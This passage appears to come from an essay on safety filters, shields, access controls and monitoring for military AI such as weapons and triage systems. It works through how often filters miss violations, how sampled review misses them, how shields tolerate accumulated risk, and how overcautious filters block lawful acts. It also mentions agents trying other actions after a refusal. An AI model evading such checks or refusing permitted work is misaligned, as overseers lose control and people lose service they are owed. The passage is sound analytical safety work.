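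| Forbidden acts proposed | Expected violations without filter | Expected violations with filter | Chance of at least one with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 1% of decisions | 10 | 0.2 | 18% |
| In 30% of decisions | 300 | 6 | 99.8% |
| In every decision | 1,000 | 20 | Almost certain |

The filter guarantees that no setting can produce more than 20 expected violations. But the setting that proposes forbidden acts 30 per cent of the time causes thirty times as many violations as the one that proposes them 1 per cent of the time, so an army with a good filter still has reason to control the settings.

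These figures assume that the filter misses the same share at every setting. A harsh setting might produce more borderline cases, which are harder to catch. If the filter missed 10 per cent of the 300 proposals, there would be 30 violations instead of 6.

A miss rate of 2 per cent is also optimistic. In the *NOMOS* comparison, there were about a fifth as many violations with the checks as without them. That fraction is not strictly a miss rate, because an agent may try something else after a refusal. If it were treated as one, there would be about 64 violations at the harsh setting and two at the mild one.

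Dispositions can matter even when the filter makes no mistakes, if its rules tolerate some risk. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with four decisions. Each time, the agent can choose a safe action or one with a 10 per cent risk of disaster, and the total risk over the four decisions must not exceed 10 per cent. The shield permits an action whenever the agent could still meet that limit by acting safely from then on. It therefore permits the risky action every time. An agent that takes the risk once stays within the limit, but one that takes it at every opportunity has a risk of

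$$1-0.9^4\approx0.34.$$

A shield that also counted past risks would prevent this, but Könighofer and colleagues note that such designs tend to be overcautious and hard to compute.

The amount of risk a shield tolerates is itself a setting. In a simulated delivery task, Könighofer and colleagues tried limits of zero, 3 and 5 per cent. Lower limits led to fewer collisions, but drones allowed a small risk learned faster and earned more reward than those allowed none, which would give engineers a reason to loosen the limit. Some shields relax it automatically as the agent improves. In a weapon, this would build setting drift into the safeguard.

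### Controlling access and monitoring conduct

Access controls reduce $S$ for everyone except the people who have access. They depend on those people choosing well and on nobody else getting in. Winfield suggested that a robot should contact a secure server and receive a cryptographic "ticket" before using its ethical functions. The ticket would confirm that the robot has the approved rules, but not that those rules are good.

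The designer must also decide what happens if the check fails. The robot shuts down in Vanderelst and Winfield's paper, but carries on without explicit ethical rules in Winfield's Robohub article. An enemy who jammed the connection could therefore shut down an army's robots under the first design, or remove their explicit ethical rules under the second.

Monitoring can detect behaviour drift, but it only helps if somebody examines enough decisions, recognises a violation and has the power to stop the system. Suppose a reviewer checks a random 5 per cent of 1,000 decisions, six of which are violations. The chance of missing all six is $0.95^6$, or about 74 per cent. Checking more decisions would help, but a strike or triage decision may cause harm before anybody reviews it.

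A clean record is also poor evidence about settings that nobody has used. If a reviewer examines 1,000 decisions and finds no violations, the true violation rate at the settings used is probably below 0.3 per cent. But the reviewer still knows almost nothing about how the system would behave if someone lowered the fairness setting.

### When the limit itself is wrong

A fixed limit can cause harm if it relies on bad information. In the water tank, the shield opens the valve when the level gets too low. If the gauge sticks at two litres, the shield will keep the valve open until the tank overflows, whatever the learner chooses.

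A weapon's natural default is to hold fire, although soldiers can die as a result if the attack was necessary. Triage has no comparable default, since leaving everyone untreated would usually be the worst choice. Könighofer and colleagues note that engineers cannot compute a shield when no safe action exists, and that the practical solution is to lower the safety requirements. A triage filter therefore needs a rule for which requirement to lower first, and lawyers and medics should write it before the emergency.

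Filters can also block lawful acts. Scarbro and Mangal's shield rejects some safe actions because it is designed for the worst error rates in its range, and they found that an older design could be too cautious to use. Clear written rules reduce this problem. In *NOMOS*, all 228 refusals in the airline tasks and 153 of 159 in the retail tasks were consistent with a reference set of rules, and the six disputed refusals involved actions that would not have changed any records. A rule that medical need comes first could work similarly if the medical facts are accurate. Proportionality is much less suitable because two careful lawyers can disagree about the same strike.

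The limit is also a setting, chosen by someone more senior, so no design can offer a guarantee against everyone. But it matters who chooses and when. A medic who has just lost a friend could change an affiliation setting in seconds. The states that adopted Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention in 1949 did not know which side's prisoners would be waiting for treatment in a future war, and no single minister can amend the article.

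Removing the adjustable settings and training one set of values into the model would have its own drawback. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) found that training a model towards a single viewpoint reduced its ability to adopt others on instruction. A triage model with one built-in morality might therefore be worse at following a legal rule that its developers had not anticipated. The study calls steerability "necessary but not sufficient for alignment", because a model must also work out which principle applies and weigh it against others.

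### Copying only good people

In practice, an army might avoid the worst profiles by choosing carefully whom to copy. Armies already select and train human medics, then let them make life-and-death decisions without any mathematical guarantee. A machine set to a good medic's profile might be safe enough, and the other 117,648 profiles would matter no more than the people the army decided not to recruit.

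Vetting the people whose moral profiles are used would work better if the software accepted only their profiles. But the safety would then come from restricting the range of profiles, and the system would no longer fit every moral profile. If the software still accepts every profile, vetting makes misuse less likely but doesn't rule it out.

A good person's profile also omits much of what makes that person good. A medic with an affiliation score of 0.6 may be fairly loyal to comrades and still refuse to leave a badly hurt prisoner waiting while treating a comrade's slight wound. The attribute values don't record that refusal, though it is part of the medic's character. In the earlier triage example, a machine with affiliation at 0.6 and merit at 0.3 treats the comrade first. An army that has vetted the medic therefore still has to test the machine, including in cases where the medic would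 override that loyalty.

Selecting a profile also protects patients only until someone changes it. With networked triage software, one authorised update could change the profile in every field hospital overnight. War can change a human medic's character too, but nobody can change the character of every medic in an army that quickly.
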